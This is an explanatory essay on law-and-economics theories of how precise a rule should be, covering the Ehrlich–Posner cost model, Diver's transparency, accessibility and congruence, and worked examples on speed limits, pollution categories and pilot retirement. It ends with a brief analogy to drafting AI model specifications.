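# How precise should a rule be? The Ehrlich–Posner and Diver models, and their use for AI model specifications

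## What is the precision of a rule, and why might there be a best amount of it?

A legislature that wants to stop people from driving too fast can forbid driving above 65 miles an hour, or it can forbid driving unreasonably fast. The two laws have the same aim but differ in how much the legislature decides in advance, which affects who must decide the rest and what kinds of mistakes follow. Scholars in law and economics, which studies laws through the costs and incentives they create, treat this as a difference in precision and have asked whether a law can be too precise as well as not precise enough.

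In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Journal of Legal Studies, 1974), Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner treated precision as a quantity with costs and benefits, which a lawmaker should set where the total cost to society is lowest. Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Yale Law Journal, 1983) applied the idea to government agencies' regulations and split precision into three qualities: clear words, ease of application and fit with the policy aim. Companies that write instructions for how AI models should behave now face a similar drafting problem.

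### Rules, standards and two kinds of precision

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses the two speed laws to distinguish rules from standards. Under the 65-mile limit, a driver breaks the law at 66 but not at 65, whatever the circumstances. Under the reasonableness law, a judge or jury has to examine the driving conditions and decide what speed would have been reasonable. The first law is a rule, which means its author mostly fixes its content before people act. The second is a standard, which means its content is mostly decided when somebody applies it.

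The word "mostly" is needed because a law can be partly a rule and partly a standard. If courts occasionally excused a driver who sped to avoid a collision or to get a sick friend to hospital, the 65-mile limit would still be a rule, though an impure one. If they excused fast driving often and unpredictably, the limit would in effect be a standard, even though it states a number. A standard can also become a rule. Korobkin imagines a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. One court holds that an apartment without heat fails the test, and later courts treat that holding as binding. The standard has then become a rule for heating, though the statute has not changed.

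In *General Characteristics of Rules*, an encyclopedia survey of the economic literature, Kaplow (1997) judges a rule's precision by what people can know in advance, not by its wording alone. He compares a law that lists the substances nobody may release into the water supply with one that forbids releasing "hazardous" substances and leaves courts to decide which ones those are. If everyone knows that the courts will follow a recent government study of the dangers, the second law works almost exactly like the first.

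"Precision" has two common meanings. One is the sense just described, fixing content in advance. Changing "not unreasonably fast" to "65" adds this kind of precision. The other is detail, or the number of distinctions the law draws. A table of speed limits by road, weather and vehicle weight is far more detailed than a single limit of 65, though both are rules. Kaplow uses the word only for detail and treats when content is fixed as a separate question. He also rejects the common assumption that standards must be more finely tuned because a judge is free to consider everything. Judges and juries have limited time, and nobody commissions extensive expert studies for an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes. A tax code draws many more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a taxpayer should pay.

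Diver uses "rule" for any wording an agency uses to express its policy, so even a ban on "unreasonable risk" counts as one. "Formulation" is a clearer name for this broad class, because "rule" can then be reserved for the opposite of a standard.

### Two ways to miss the aim

Suppose the speed law is meant to prevent driving whose danger outweighs the time it saves. A limit of 65 is over-inclusive because it prohibits driving 70 on a dry, empty highway at noon, where that speed is safe enough to be worth the time saved. It is also under-inclusive because it allows driving 60 in thick fog, which is too dangerous to justify the time saved. A single limit usually produces both errors, and raising or lowering it mostly trades one for the other.

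People also adjust their behavior to where a rule draws the line. In Korobkin's example, a town bans noise above 100 decibels in residential streets after ten at night. A selfish reveler can legally play his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, a few inches from a sleeping neighbor, even though he could end the nuisance by putting on headphones. The ban may even encourage noise just below the limit. Over-inclusion can matter much less. A ban on leaving any litter in a park covers apple cores, which do no lasting harm, but picking one up takes a picnicker almost no effort. A lawmaker therefore needs to estimate both the size of a rule's errors and how much harm they do.

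A standard can also be over-inclusive or under-inclusive in application, even when its words match its purpose perfectly. A court could in principle draw the right line in every case, but courts make mistakes or decide that a closer look is not worth the expense, and drivers have to guess beforehand what speed a court will accept. Some will guess too high and drive dangerously without knowing it, while others will drive too slowly to be safe and waste their time.

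### Complaints from both directions

By the time Diver wrote, American agencies were under attack for both faults. He opens with an Oregon state judge who, in 1973, barred a liquor licensing board from rejecting more applications until it had written rules that made its "public interest" test more specific. In 1980, Senate committee staff complained that the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, relied on vague standards that left him with unbridled discretion. The same year, an Oregon court found that the state's dental board could not revoke a dentist's license for "unprofessional conduct", because neither statute nor rule had defined the phrase.

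The opposite complaint, that rules were too rigid, was just as easy to find. In 1969 a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider requests for waivers from its "clear channel" rules, which protected certain radio stations from interference. The judges thought that a system of inflexible regulations with no waiver procedure was legally doubtful. In 1982 the political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan deplored the spread of uniform requirements to situations where they made no sense.

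None of these critics was obviously wrong, but each judged a formulation by the defect in front of them, and fixing one defect tends to cause the other. If the liquor board had obeyed the judge by refusing every license within 500 feet of an existing bar, an applicant at 480 feet, on a street where another bar would bother nobody, would have had the same grievance as the radio station. A court that orders more precision in one case and more flexibility in the next needs a way to tell the cases apart, and Diver found none in use. He said, adapting a phrase from Judge J. Skelly Wright, that those who judge regulations need a "standard for standards". His article grew partly out of a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies make decisions.

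### What earlier scholars had worked out

Gifford (1971), in *Communication of Legal Standards, Policy Development, and Effective Conduct Regulation*, quotes Thomas Aquinas, who took from the ancient philosophers the point that no lawmaker can foresee every case. Aquinas added that even a lawmaker who could should not list them all, because the list would cause confusion. Gifford argues that vague laws give people less information about how to act, but that more detail may not guide them better, because it often never reaches them. In his account, most people follow a popular version of the law ("do not steal"), not the statutory differences between larceny, embezzlement and burglary.

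Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, writing between the two economic articles, took from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Jhering the term "formal realizability", meaning the degree to which a command tells an official to respond in a fixed way to easily recognizable facts. An age of majority of 21 has a great deal of it, and for that very reason it disqualifies some mature people of 20 and lets in some immature people of 22. (Kennedy describes this loss as a sacrifice of "precision", by which he means fit with the purpose, so that on his usage the sharp numerical rule is the imprecise one.)

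Kennedy also denied that any neutral calculation could settle the choice. He thought that arguments for rigid rules go together with individualism and arguments for flexible standards with altruism, and that the conflict between those outlooks is too deep to resolve by adding up costs and benefits. Diver also saw a conflict of values but drew the opposite conclusion. He granted that fairness supports both sides, because clear categories help to secure equal treatment, while a close fit with the policy aim gives better results in individual cases. Because such values conflict, he argued, a conscientious rulemaker has to convert them into a common measure, and he proposed social utility, which is used in welfare economics. This explains why Diver thought a calculation was worth attempting, but it does not really answer Kennedy, who could reply that the choice of measure is itself part of the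 dispute.

### Stopping at the right point

More detail can reduce both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, but somebody has to study each new distinction and get it agreed, drivers have to learn it, and police and courts have to apply it. Kaplow points out that it would be a mistake simply to minimize this burden, since the least burdensome laws would permit everything or impose the same speed limit on every road. The sensible goal is the amount of precision at which the benefits exceed the burden by the widest margin.

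In this invented example, a highway authority starts with a single speed limit of 65 and considers three refinements in turn. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Refinement | Saving from fewer errors | Added cost | Net effect of this step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit in rain | 10 | 3 | +7 | 7 |
| Lower limit at night | 5 | 4 | +1 | 8 |
| Separate limits by vehicle weight | 3 | 6 | −3 | 5 |

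The authority should adopt the first two refinements and stop. Adopting all three would still be better than the single limit by 5 million dollars a year, but worse than adopting only two by 3 million. An official who asked only whether the whole package saved more than it cost would therefore approve the third refinement too. The official should ask whether each additional refinement saves more than it costs, which economists call marginal reasoning. This works well in the example because the savings shrink and the costs grow with each refinement, presumably since a sensible drafter makes the most important distinctions first.

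The same logic applies to the other kind of precision, which is how much of a rule's content is fixed in advance. A legislature that replaces "not unreasonably fast" with a number has to do the research and debate at the outset, but it saves drivers and courts some of the work of deciding case by case. It should keep settling questions in advance as long as the next one costs less to settle early than late, including the cost of errors in each case.

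Switching from a standard to a rule, or from one number to a large table, changes several things at once, and an authority that stopped at the first step that brought no net benefit could miss a better formulation further on. Diver's procedure allows for this by having the rulemaker estimate the net social benefit of each rival wording of a policy and choose the highest. He applies the marginal test, for which he cites Ehrlich and Posner, to the question of how many rules an agency should make. Within its budget and authority, the agency should keep adding rules as long as the last one brings more benefit than cost.

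Neither version gives a single best level of precision for law in general. Kaplow expects detail to be most useful where the harm varies widely from one person's conduct to another's and where people can easily find out which category they belong to. If most cars were about equally dangerous in all weather, one speed limit would be enough, and refining it would not be worthwhile. Diver concludes that the right degree of precision depends on who writes a rule, who enforces it and who has to obey it, and he calls generalizations on the subject "inherently suspect". The subtraction in the table is easy, but a real highway authority would first have to estimate the numbers, which is most of the difficulty.

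### Commands addressed to AI models

The same problem arises outside public bodies, and Kaplow notes that the benefits of more detailed rules matter equally in contracts and in the internal organization of firms. A model specification is a written document in which an AI developer states how its models should behave, whatever the developer calls it. Its drafters might write "never state the dose of a prescription drug", which would leave a nurse without a figure she needs, or "give medical information when it is safe and useful", which leaves the model a good deal of room to misjudge. The specification is distinct from the trained behavior policy, which is the pattern of responses that a model gives after training. A developer can make a sentence in the specification more precise and find that the model's responses have become no more predictable, much as a legislature can refine its definition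 of larceny while the public goes on following "do not steal".

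## How do Ehrlich and Posner find the best level of precision?

Ehrlich and Posner want a lawmaker to minimize a law's total cost to everyone it affects. For a speed law, this cost includes the legislature's hearings and debates, the time drivers spend working out what the law requires, the wages of police and judges, and the harm from accidents that a badly fitting law fails to prevent.

These costs fall on different people, who would each choose a different law if they counted only their own share. A legislature that wanted to save itself work would enact "drive reasonably" and leave the rest to the courts, while a police department with the same aim would ask for a numerical speed limit. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, credit Ehrlich and Posner's 1974 article with the idea that the choice should depend on the total cost. They also report several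 of the article's predictions and add their own equations. Diver drew on the article for his list of costs.

### The costs that precision changes

Diver says he based his four groups of costs "loosely" on Ehrlich and Posner's, so his list is a good guide to the costs they counted, but it may not group them the same way.

The cost of making a law comes from gathering information about its likely effects and getting the people who must approve it to agree. Both usually cost more when the law is more precise. To set a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, a legislature needs evidence about accidents at different speeds. Members who all supported "reasonable" driving may discover that some of them meant 60 and others 70. The legislature recovers part of this cost later, because a precise law leaves it fewer questions to settle by amendment.

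Applying the law also costs money, for the people it governs and for officials. Precise wording usually reduces this cost. If a driver and a prosecutor can both predict what a court would decide, they have little reason to go to court. Fon and Parisi add that lawyers can give cheaper advice when a law spells out the consequences in advance, so more people are likely to find out what it requires. They treat the cost of making a law as fixed, since the legislature pays it once, and the cost of adjudication as variable, since somebody pays it each time a court applies the law.

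Precision also increases compliance, because people who know exactly what a rule forbids can tell when they are about to break it and have less hope of arguing their way out afterward. Diver counts a further saving, since would-be violators spend less on evasion and concealment, and that spending benefits nobody else. But compliance can fall if the law becomes so long and intricate that people struggle to find the provision that applies to them.

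The cost of errors is the hardest to predict. Drafters make errors of misspecification when they write a flawed rule, such as a speed limit that makes no allowance for fog. Drivers and judges make errors of misapplication when they misread a vague law. Diver points out that making a law more precise may only replace one kind of error with the other. Lawmakers can correct a misspecified rule later, but amending it is expensive, and the rule does harm in the meantime.

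The misspecification is more serious when the regulated conduct varies more. According to Fon and Parisi, Ehrlich and Posner predicted in 1974 that lawmakers would use rules more often where conduct is homogeneous. If nearly everyone who drives at 70 creates about the same danger, a limit of 65 will produce few errors. This prediction is compatible with Kaplow's expectation that detail is most useful where harm varies widely. A single simple rule performs badly when conduct varies, and a lawmaker can respond either by writing more detailed rules or by using a standard.

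### Where to stop

By the marginal test from the highway authority's example, precision is at its best level when a very small further addition would save exactly what it cost. The test works only if each addition saves less or costs more than the one before, and Fon and Parisi assume both. They describe the first assumption, that each further degree of specificity adds less value, as consistent with Ehrlich and Posner.

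Their own equation makes the condition explicit. Let *s* stand for how specific the law is and *N* for how many times people and courts apply it. *V*(*s*) is the value of the law each time it applies, *C*(*s*) is the cost of adjudicating it each time, and *F*(*s*) is the fixed cost of making it. Leaving aside some other influences that they include, the lawmaker chooses *s* to make this quantity as large as possible:

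*N* × *V*(*s*) − *F*(*s*) − *N* × *C*(*s*)

The best *s* satisfies the condition

*N* × (*V*′(*s*) − *C*′(*s*)) = *F*′(*s*)

where the prime marks mean the rate at which each quantity changes as the law becomes slightly more specific. *C*′ is negative, because specificity makes adjudication cheaper, so subtracting it adds a saving. The left side is therefore the benefit of a little more specificity over all *N* applications, and the right side is the extra cost of writing it. Suppose that courts will apply a law 1,000 times, and that one more refinement would add 20 dollars of value and save 30 dollars of adjudication each time. The refinement is worth making if it costs less than 50,000 dollars to draft and agree.

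The equation has no separate term for over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Fon and Parisi discuss the losses when a specific rule fits the facts badly, but they then assume that a law's value always rises with its specificity. This assumption is stronger than Diver's, since he allows that making a rule more precise can produce worse results.

### An example with numbers

The next example is invented and does not come from the 1974 article. An environmental agency limits how much of a pollutant factories may release into rivers. The same amount does more harm in some rivers than in others, and some industries can reduce their releases more cheaply than others. A single limit would therefore be too strict for many factories and too lenient for others. The agency can sort the factories into *n* categories and write a separate limit for each.

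All costs are in millions of dollars a year. Misfit, the loss from limits that are too strict or too lenient, costs 600/*n*. Disputes cost 300/*n*, which falls as *n* rises because factories have less reason to contest a limit that suits them. Rulemaking costs 4*n*, or $4 million a year for each category, with the cost of research and negotiation spread over the years the category lasts.

| Categories | Misfit | Disputes | Rulemaking | Total |
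|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 300 | 4 | 904 |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 130 |
| 15 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 20 | 30 | 15 | 80 | 125 |
| 45 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 180 | 200 |

The total is lowest at 15 categories. Adding the fifteenth category saves about 4.3 million in misfit and disputes and costs 4 million in rulemaking, while adding a sixteenth would save only 3.75 million for the same 4 million. Calculus gives the same answer, since 900/*n* + 4*n* is smallest when *n* is the square root of 900/4. At 15 categories, rulemaking costs 60 million, the same as misfit and disputes together, but this equality results from the formulas used in the example. An agency whose costs followed different formulas might do best where one of the two amounts was much larger than the other.

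The agency does not need perfect estimates. A moderate mistake adds little to the total, which would be 123 million with 12 categories and 122 million with 18. A large mistake adds much more, and on these figures having too few categories is worse than having too many. Ten too few would raise the total to 200 million, compared with 136 million for ten too many.

Now suppose there are four times as many factories, so misfit and disputes cost four times as much for any given number of categories. The best number of categories rises from 15 to 30, for a total cost of 240 million, compared with 300 million if the agency kept 15. Finer distinctions are now worthwhile because each category improves the treatment of four times as many factories but costs no more to write. The best number doubles rather than quadruples because each additional category still saves less than the one before.

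If the number of factories stays the same but each category costs 16 million a year instead of 4 million, the formula gives 7.5 categories. The agency cannot write half a category, and eight is very slightly cheaper than seven. Rulemaking might become this expensive because more people had to agree to each limit, or because new technology forced the agency to rewrite each limit four times as often. If the number of factories quadrupled along with the cost of each category, the best number of categories would again be 15, but the total cost would be 480 million.

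The example compares rules by the number of distinctions they draw, which is precision in Kaplow's sense of detail. It does not compare a rule with a standard. A standard such as a ban on "unreasonable discharges" has no *n* to put into the formula. It might be cheap to write, and courts might later draw two distinctions or thirty. The agency would have to estimate the standard's total cost separately and compare it with 120 million. If the standard cost 110 million, the agency should use it, even though 15 categories would still be the best rule.

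The formulas also assume that more categories always make the law easier to apply. In practice, factory managers would have to find the right category, and some would argue about which one they belonged in. If this raised costs by 2 million dollars a year for each category, the best number of categories would fall from 15 to 12. The example also ignores that a factory might change its operations just enough to qualify for a more lenient category, which would make each new boundary less useful than the agency expected.

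### Legislatures, courts and the number who must agree

Agreement is harder to reach when more people take part and when their values are further apart. For this reason, Diver, citing Ehrlich and Posner for comparison, expects legislatures and commissions with several members to prefer open-ended wording. A hundred legislators can agree to forbid unreasonable speed without agreeing on what speed is reasonable. Diver expects the preference to be especially strong when fewer people will work out the details later, as when a legislature leaves them to an agency with a single head.

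This predicts what legislatures will do and partly justifies it, because the time legislators spend arguing is a cost to society. But a legislature might also choose vague words to avoid blame for an unpopular number, even when the number would be better for everyone else. Both motives lead to vague statutes, so finding many vague statutes would not show that legislatures were minimizing total cost.

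A judge can interpret a vague statute without winning a hundred legislators' votes, and can look closely at the facts of one dispute. But each case requires a new inquiry that somebody has to pay for. Precedent reduces this repeated cost, as in Korobkin's example of the "habitable" apartment. The first court's decision about heating is much like drafting a more precise rule, because the parties and the court pay for it once and everyone can use it afterward.

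Courts also settle only the questions that people bring to them. Fon and Parisi argue that where disputes are rare and varied, a legislature that tried to cover every possibility would waste most of its effort on situations that never arose. A vague statute with precedent avoids this. But a lawmaker has to weigh that saving against the losses of landlords and tenants who had to act before any court had ruled, and against the risk that a judge who has seen one unusual apartment will lay down a poor rule for all the others.

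The difficulty of reaching agreement also depends on the existing law. Much of continental Europe has civil codes, which set out whole areas of private law as a connected system, so a legislature that changes one article may have to adjust several others. Fon and Parisi conclude that lawmakers should put less detail into such a code than into an ordinary statute, because each detail is harder to add and change.

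Fon and Parisi also conclude that laws should be more specific when specialized courts, such as tax courts, apply them. This result is less secure, because it rests on their assumption that each additional detail saves specialized judges more work than it saves ordinary judges. One could just as naturally assume that a tax expert needs fewer instructions. Fon and Parisi come close to that view when they say, in discussing complicated subjects, that more skilled judges would justify less specific laws. In their model, complexity alone has no definite effect on how specific laws should be, because it adds to the work of both writing detailed laws and applying vague ones.

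### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Diver cites Ehrlich and Posner when he distinguishes external rules, which tell the public how to behave, from internal rules, which tell officials how to enforce them. A state might forbid driving above 65 mph while its police chief tells officers to ignore anyone below 72 unless the road is wet. Internal rules usually set enforcement priorities, as this one does, though some directly contradict the public law.

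Diver expects internal rules to be less precise. Deciding how best to use a limited number of investigators or prosecutors involves many considerations, and a simple rule could send them to the wrong places. An agency can also guide its staff by selecting, training and supervising them, whereas a driver may know only the posted speed limit. This reasoning fails for officials who work far from their supervisors, as most inspectors do. Diver argues that detailed written instructions then have to replace close supervision. In 1978 the Supreme Court required workplace safety inspections to follow a plan with specific, neutral criteria. Businesses can also use such a plan to learn what they have to make available to inspectors.

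In 1776, Jeremy Bentham suggested nearly the opposite of the arrangement Diver expects. As Fon and Parisi describe it, the public would learn general standards, and judges would apply them by creating rules for individual cases. Bentham therefore wanted more precision on the officials' side, where Diver expects less.

A lawmaker who weighs costs could accept either arrangement, depending on what each audience has to learn and decide. Drivers can quickly learn a speed limit of 65 and use it all day, so it makes sense to make the public rule precise. With theft, most people can stay within the law by following Gifford's "do not steal", but a court has to tell burglary from embezzlement before it can pass sentence. The lawmaker therefore has to estimate the cost of detail separately for the people who obey a law and the people who enforce it.

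### Rules that go out of date

A speed limit of 65 may be sensible for one decade's cars but too low for the next decade's, which have better brakes and tires. A law against unreasonable speed needs no amendment, because courts can take the better brakes and tires into account. Fon and Parisi credit Ehrlich and Posner with the point that lawmakers have to revise laws more often when circumstances change, and that detailed rules go out of date sooner than general ones.

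They say that earlier models had not made the best level of specificity depend explicitly on how fast circumstances were likely to change, so they added this to their own. They assume that faster change makes any law less valuable and reduces the benefit of each additional detail, so the best level of specificity falls as change speeds up. The best level rises as people use the law more often, for the same reason that the environmental agency needed more categories when there were more factories.

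In a new and growing industry, these two effects work against each other. More disputes arise each year, which favors detail, but practices also change quickly, which favors general wording. Lawmakers would have to estimate both effects to know which is larger. Once the industry settles, practices change more slowly, and if disputes are still becoming more common, both effects favor more detailed law. A body that can amend its rules quickly and cheaply can also make them more detailed than a legislature that revisits a subject once in a generation, because the body loses less when its rules go out of date.

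Fon and Parisi tested whether lawmakers had behaved this way by counting the provisions on different subjects in three European civil codes and two draft codes. The French code of 1804 had 387 provisions on contracts and sales but only 5 on torts (wrongs, such as careless injury, for which a victim can sue). Fon and Parisi attribute the difference to the industrial revolution, which was creating new kinds of accidents and would soon have made a detailed list of wrongs obsolete. The German code of 1900 had 30 provisions on torts, and the draft European and Israeli codes of 2004 had 62 and 54. They argue that accidents were by then changing less quickly than during the industrial revolution.

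The counts fit the prediction but are weak evidence for it, and Fon and Parisi themselves call the evidence "anecdotal". A long article may contain more detail than several short ones, and the number of articles does not show how much detail courts have added. The French code also came early in the industrial revolution, so its drafters would have had to foresee much of the change that supposedly explains their brevity. Fon and Parisi also infer from general history how fast each area of law was changing, rather than measuring it, which makes it easier to explain almost any pattern of numbers.

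## What are transparency, accessibility and congruence, and how can they be measured?

Diver describes both rules and standards by their transparency (clear words), accessibility (ease of application) and congruence (fit with the policy aim). Drafters can use these qualities to compare a rule with a standard. Counting categories, as the environmental agency did, does not help them do this.

### Three qualities and the complaints behind them

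A formulation is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone in the relevant community accepts. Courts require a minimum of transparency through the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which lets judges strike down a law so unclear that people cannot tell what it forbids. Diver gives the example of an academic rule against "misconduct", which came before a federal appeals court in 1969. Critics said it gave students too little guidance about how to behave. Critics of official discretion make a similar complaint, and in 1970 the Administrative Conference (ACUS) urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to put into rules, as far as feasible, the standards it used to decide who had to register.

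A formulation is accessible if its audience can apply it to a concrete situation without too much difficulty or effort. People who want a simpler tax code are usually asking for this. Even if every term in a tax provision has an exact definition, a taxpayer may still find it hard to work out what the provision means for her. People who propose more "per se" rules in antitrust law also want accessibility. These rules determine whether a business practice is legal by its type, so a court does not have to study its effects on competition.

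A formulation is congruent if it produces the behavior the policymaker wanted. Lawyers complain of poor congruence when they attack an "irrebuttable presumption", which treats one fact as proof of another and gives people no chance to show otherwise. For example, if disability benefits depended on date of birth, a claimant could object that it doesn't show whether someone can work. Diver takes this argument from a 1982 appeals court decision, but he notes that the Supreme Court vacated the decision in 1983, so the argument isn't settled law.

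Other writers use overlapping terms. Diver presumes that Kennedy's "formal realizability" means the same as transparency, but Kennedy's term also covers how easily an official can recognize the relevant facts, which is partly a matter of accessibility. For example, a ban on pilots with blood pressure above a stated figure is clear to anyone, but nobody can apply it without an instrument. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller used "congruence" for the fit between the law as written and the law as officials apply it. Diver uses it for the fit between the written words and the policy behind them, so officials could apply a rule exactly as written and congruence could still be poor.

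### Three ways to retire a pilot

Diver imagines a policymaker who has to decide when commercial pilots must stop flying. The policymaker wants a pilot to retire once the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. To take invented figures, if an accident would cost 500 million dollars and a replacement costs 200,000, a pilot should retire when his chance of causing an accident rises above 1 in 2,500. Nobody can measure one pilot's risk that finely, so the policymaker has to find words that pilots, airlines and inspectors can actually use. Diver offers three formulations:

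- Model I bars anyone from piloting a commercial airplane after his sixtieth birthday.
- Model II bars anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident".
- Model III bars anyone who falls into a disqualifying category in a set of tables. The tables combine years and level of experience, hours flown, age, height, weight, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and other vital signs.

Model I is a simple rule, which Diver took from a real federal regulation. Model II is a standard, and Model III is a highly detailed rule.

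### Why the words alone can mislead

A rule's transparency depends on what its audience knows as well as on its words, as with Kaplow's ban on "hazardous" substances. Model I looks the most transparent because everyone knows what a sixtieth birthday is, while people can disagree widely about which risks are unreasonable. But Diver points out that if everyone in aviation had come to understand "unreasonable risk of accident" to mean "older than 60", the two formulations would be equally transparent. He thought such a shared understanding implausible for pilots. He assumes that the people who read a regulation usually share enough experience to give its words a fairly stable meaning, and he rejects the view that readers can make a text mean whatever they like.

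Disability benefits are a real example of similar words having very different effects. In the United States, state agencies make the first decisions on claims for federal benefits, and administrative law judges hear appeals. Both must deny a claim if the claimant's impairment is not "severe", but in the early 1980s they used slightly different definitions of the word. The Social Security Administration's *The Bellmon Report* (1982) compares how judges and a team of reviewers, who used the state agencies' definition, decided the same claims. Because they found the impairment not severe, the judges denied 11 percent of the claims and the reviewers denied 39 percent. The Social Security Administration thought the definitions were too similar to explain this gap, and suspected that the two groups had different views and procedures for applying them.

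A short rule can also be less accessible than it looks. Model II is shorter and easier to remember than Model III, but to make carefully the one judgment it seems to require, an inspector may have to ask about a pilot's heart, eyesight, experience and alertness, and then decide how much each matters. Diver thinks these inquiries could be as numerous and complex as those in Model III's tables, which at least supply the answers.

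Model II comes close to restating the policy, but it fits the policy best only if readers take "unreasonable" to mean that the expected cost of accidents exceeds the cost of a replacement. An inspector might consider any avoidable risk to passengers unreasonable, whatever a new pilot costs, and would then ground pilots whom the policymaker wanted to keep flying.

### Why the three qualities conflict

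Everyone who applies Model I will reach the same answer, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let others fly who should stop. Model II is short and roughly faithful to the policy, but inspectors will interpret it differently. Model III may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones by objective measurements, but applying it takes a great deal of work. Diver's more extreme examples include a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel, which would be perfectly clear but impossible to defend, and the command "immorality is prohibited", which might match its moral aim exactly but would give nobody fair warning.

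This conflict arises because no single fact that an inspector can readily check separates dangerous pilots from safe ones, not because the definitions force it. If every pilot became dangerous on his sixtieth birthday and none earlier, Model I would be clear, easy to apply and accurate. If doctors invented a cheap test that predicted accidents well from one number, a drafter could write a rule that did well on all three qualities. How severe the conflict is therefore depends on what people know about the subject as well as on the drafter's skill.

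The drafter could keep the age limit and add an exception for unusually fit pilots in their sixties. Diver argues that the drafter would then face the same choice again in defining "unusually fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a requirement to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. A full set of medical tables would return the drafter to Model III. The exception would also do nothing about an unfit pilot of 55. Diver concludes that the search for a formulation without tradeoffs seems hopeless. An exception could still be worth having if it kept many good pilots flying and only those over 60 had to deal with the vague words or the tables.

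Another response is to keep "unreasonable risk" and list what inspectors should consider, such as age, physical condition, alertness, skill and experience. Diver thinks such lists add little clarity if they leave the meaning and weight of each factor open. Two inspectors could consider a 58-year-old pilot's experience and high blood pressure and reach opposite conclusions. If the drafter sets the weights, the rule becomes harder to apply or fits the policy less well.

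Officials who decided disability claims in the 1970s had such a list. When the medical criteria did not settle a claim, state agencies had to consider the claimant's age, education and work experience. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, examined ten of these agencies. GAO's *The Social Security Administration Should Provide More Management and Leadership* (1976) reports that the agencies had no adequate guidance on how much weight to give each factor, so all ten had written their own. Officials in nine of the ten states told GAO that the factors left too much room for individual judgment.

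### An experiment with four inspectors

Diver suggested testing how people understand a formulation instead of guessing. Researchers would ask a random sample of its intended audience to apply it to hypothetical cases. The proportion of answers that matched the rulemaker's would measure congruence. How much respondents agreed with one another, whether or not they were right, would measure transparency. A shorter average time would indicate greater accessibility, and a more realistic experiment could also measure the money they spent.

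In the following invented version, four inspectors decide whether each of ten pilots may keep flying, which produces 40 answers for each formulation. The rulemaker has already studied the ten pilots closely and decided which should retire. Diver does not specify how to calculate agreement, so the example uses the proportion of pairs of inspectors who give the same answer. Four inspectors make six pairs, which gives 60 comparisons across the ten pilots.

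| Formulation | Verdicts on the ten pilots | Congruence | Agreement | Time per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model I (age 60) | 7 unanimous and right, 3 unanimous and wrong | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1 minute |
| Model II ("unreasonable risk") | 6 unanimous and right, 4 split 2–2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 15 minutes |
| Model III (tables) | 8 unanimous and right, 1 unanimous and wrong, 1 split 3–1 for the right answer | 0.875 | 0.95 | 40 minutes |

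Under Model I the inspectors only check birth dates, so they always agree. They are wrong about three pilots. Perhaps they ground two healthy 62-year-olds and pass a 57-year-old with failing eyesight. They are right about the other seven, so 28 of their 40 decisions are correct.

Under Model II, the inspectors give 24 right answers in the six unanimous cases and two in each of the four split cases, so 32 of the 40 answers are right. All six pairs of inspectors agree in a unanimous case, but only two pairs agree in a 2–2 split, so 44 of the 60 pairs agree. Under Model III, 35 of the 40 answers are right and 57 of the 60 pairs agree.

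Model II produces more right answers than Model I but treats pilots less equally. In the four disputed cases, whether a pilot keeps his career depends on which inspector he meets. The three pilots whom Model I misjudges at least know the result in advance. The inspectors apply Model I perfectly, so all its wrong answers come from misspecification, whereas Model II's probably come from misapplication. Better training might therefore reduce Model II's errors but could not reduce Model I's.

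Model III has the highest congruence and nearly perfect agreement, but it takes 40 times as long as Model I. The table does not show how many minutes an additional right answer is worth. The rulemaker would need Diver's estimates of social costs and benefits to decide that.

### How far to trust the scores

An agreement score of 0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because inspectors who tossed coins would agree about half the time. Four inspectors who answer yes or no can never score below one-third, since even a 2–2 split leaves two of the six pairs in agreement. The sample is also small. The difference in congruence between Models II and III comes from three answers out of 40.

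Congruence also depends on which cases researchers choose. If they added ten healthy 35-year-olds whom every inspector correctly passed, congruence would rise to 0.85 for Model I and 0.90 for Model II. The gap between the models would shrink by half, even though neither formulation had changed. To avoid this, researchers would need to include easy and difficult cases in the proportions that inspectors meet at work.

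The measures of congruence and transparency also overlap. A formulation that scores 1.00 for congruence must also score 1.00 for agreement, because inspectors who all give the rulemaker's answer also agree with one another. "Immorality is prohibited" would score poorly for congruence if the people applying it had different ideas of immorality, however well its words matched the rulemaker's aim. The experiment measures how well a formulation fits the policy when people use it, including the effects of their misunderstandings.

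Diver thought the measures were "at best only expensive proxies" for the values behind them. He values transparency partly because it helps to secure equal treatment, but four inspectors who shared a prejudice against short pilots could agree perfectly when applying a vague standard. He connects accessibility with dignity because people who can apply the formulation to their own circumstances can take part in decisions about themselves. Researchers couldn't tell from the inspectors' 40 minutes whether a pilot could work through the tables at home or get the measurements he needed. They would also have to test pilots, which would add to the expense.

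The congruence score also gives every wrong answer the same weight, whether the rule grounds a safe pilot or passes a dangerous one, and whether the pilot is close to the risk threshold or far from it. In discussing disability benefits, Diver argues that a mistake does more harm the further the case is from the boundary. Misclassifying 100,000 people with borderline disabilities does much less harm than misclassifying 100,000 who are either healthy or completely immobile. If Model I's errors involved only pilots close to the risk threshold and Model II's involved pilots far above it, Model I could do less harm despite its lower score.

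### Trials on real claims

Seven years before Diver's article, GAO ran a test much like his experiment. It gave ten state agencies the same 221 disability claims, with the same medical and vocational evidence, and asked each agency to approve the claim, deny it or request more evidence. All ten gave the same response on only 48 claims, or 22 percent. The agencies' approval rates ranged from 31 to 47 percent.

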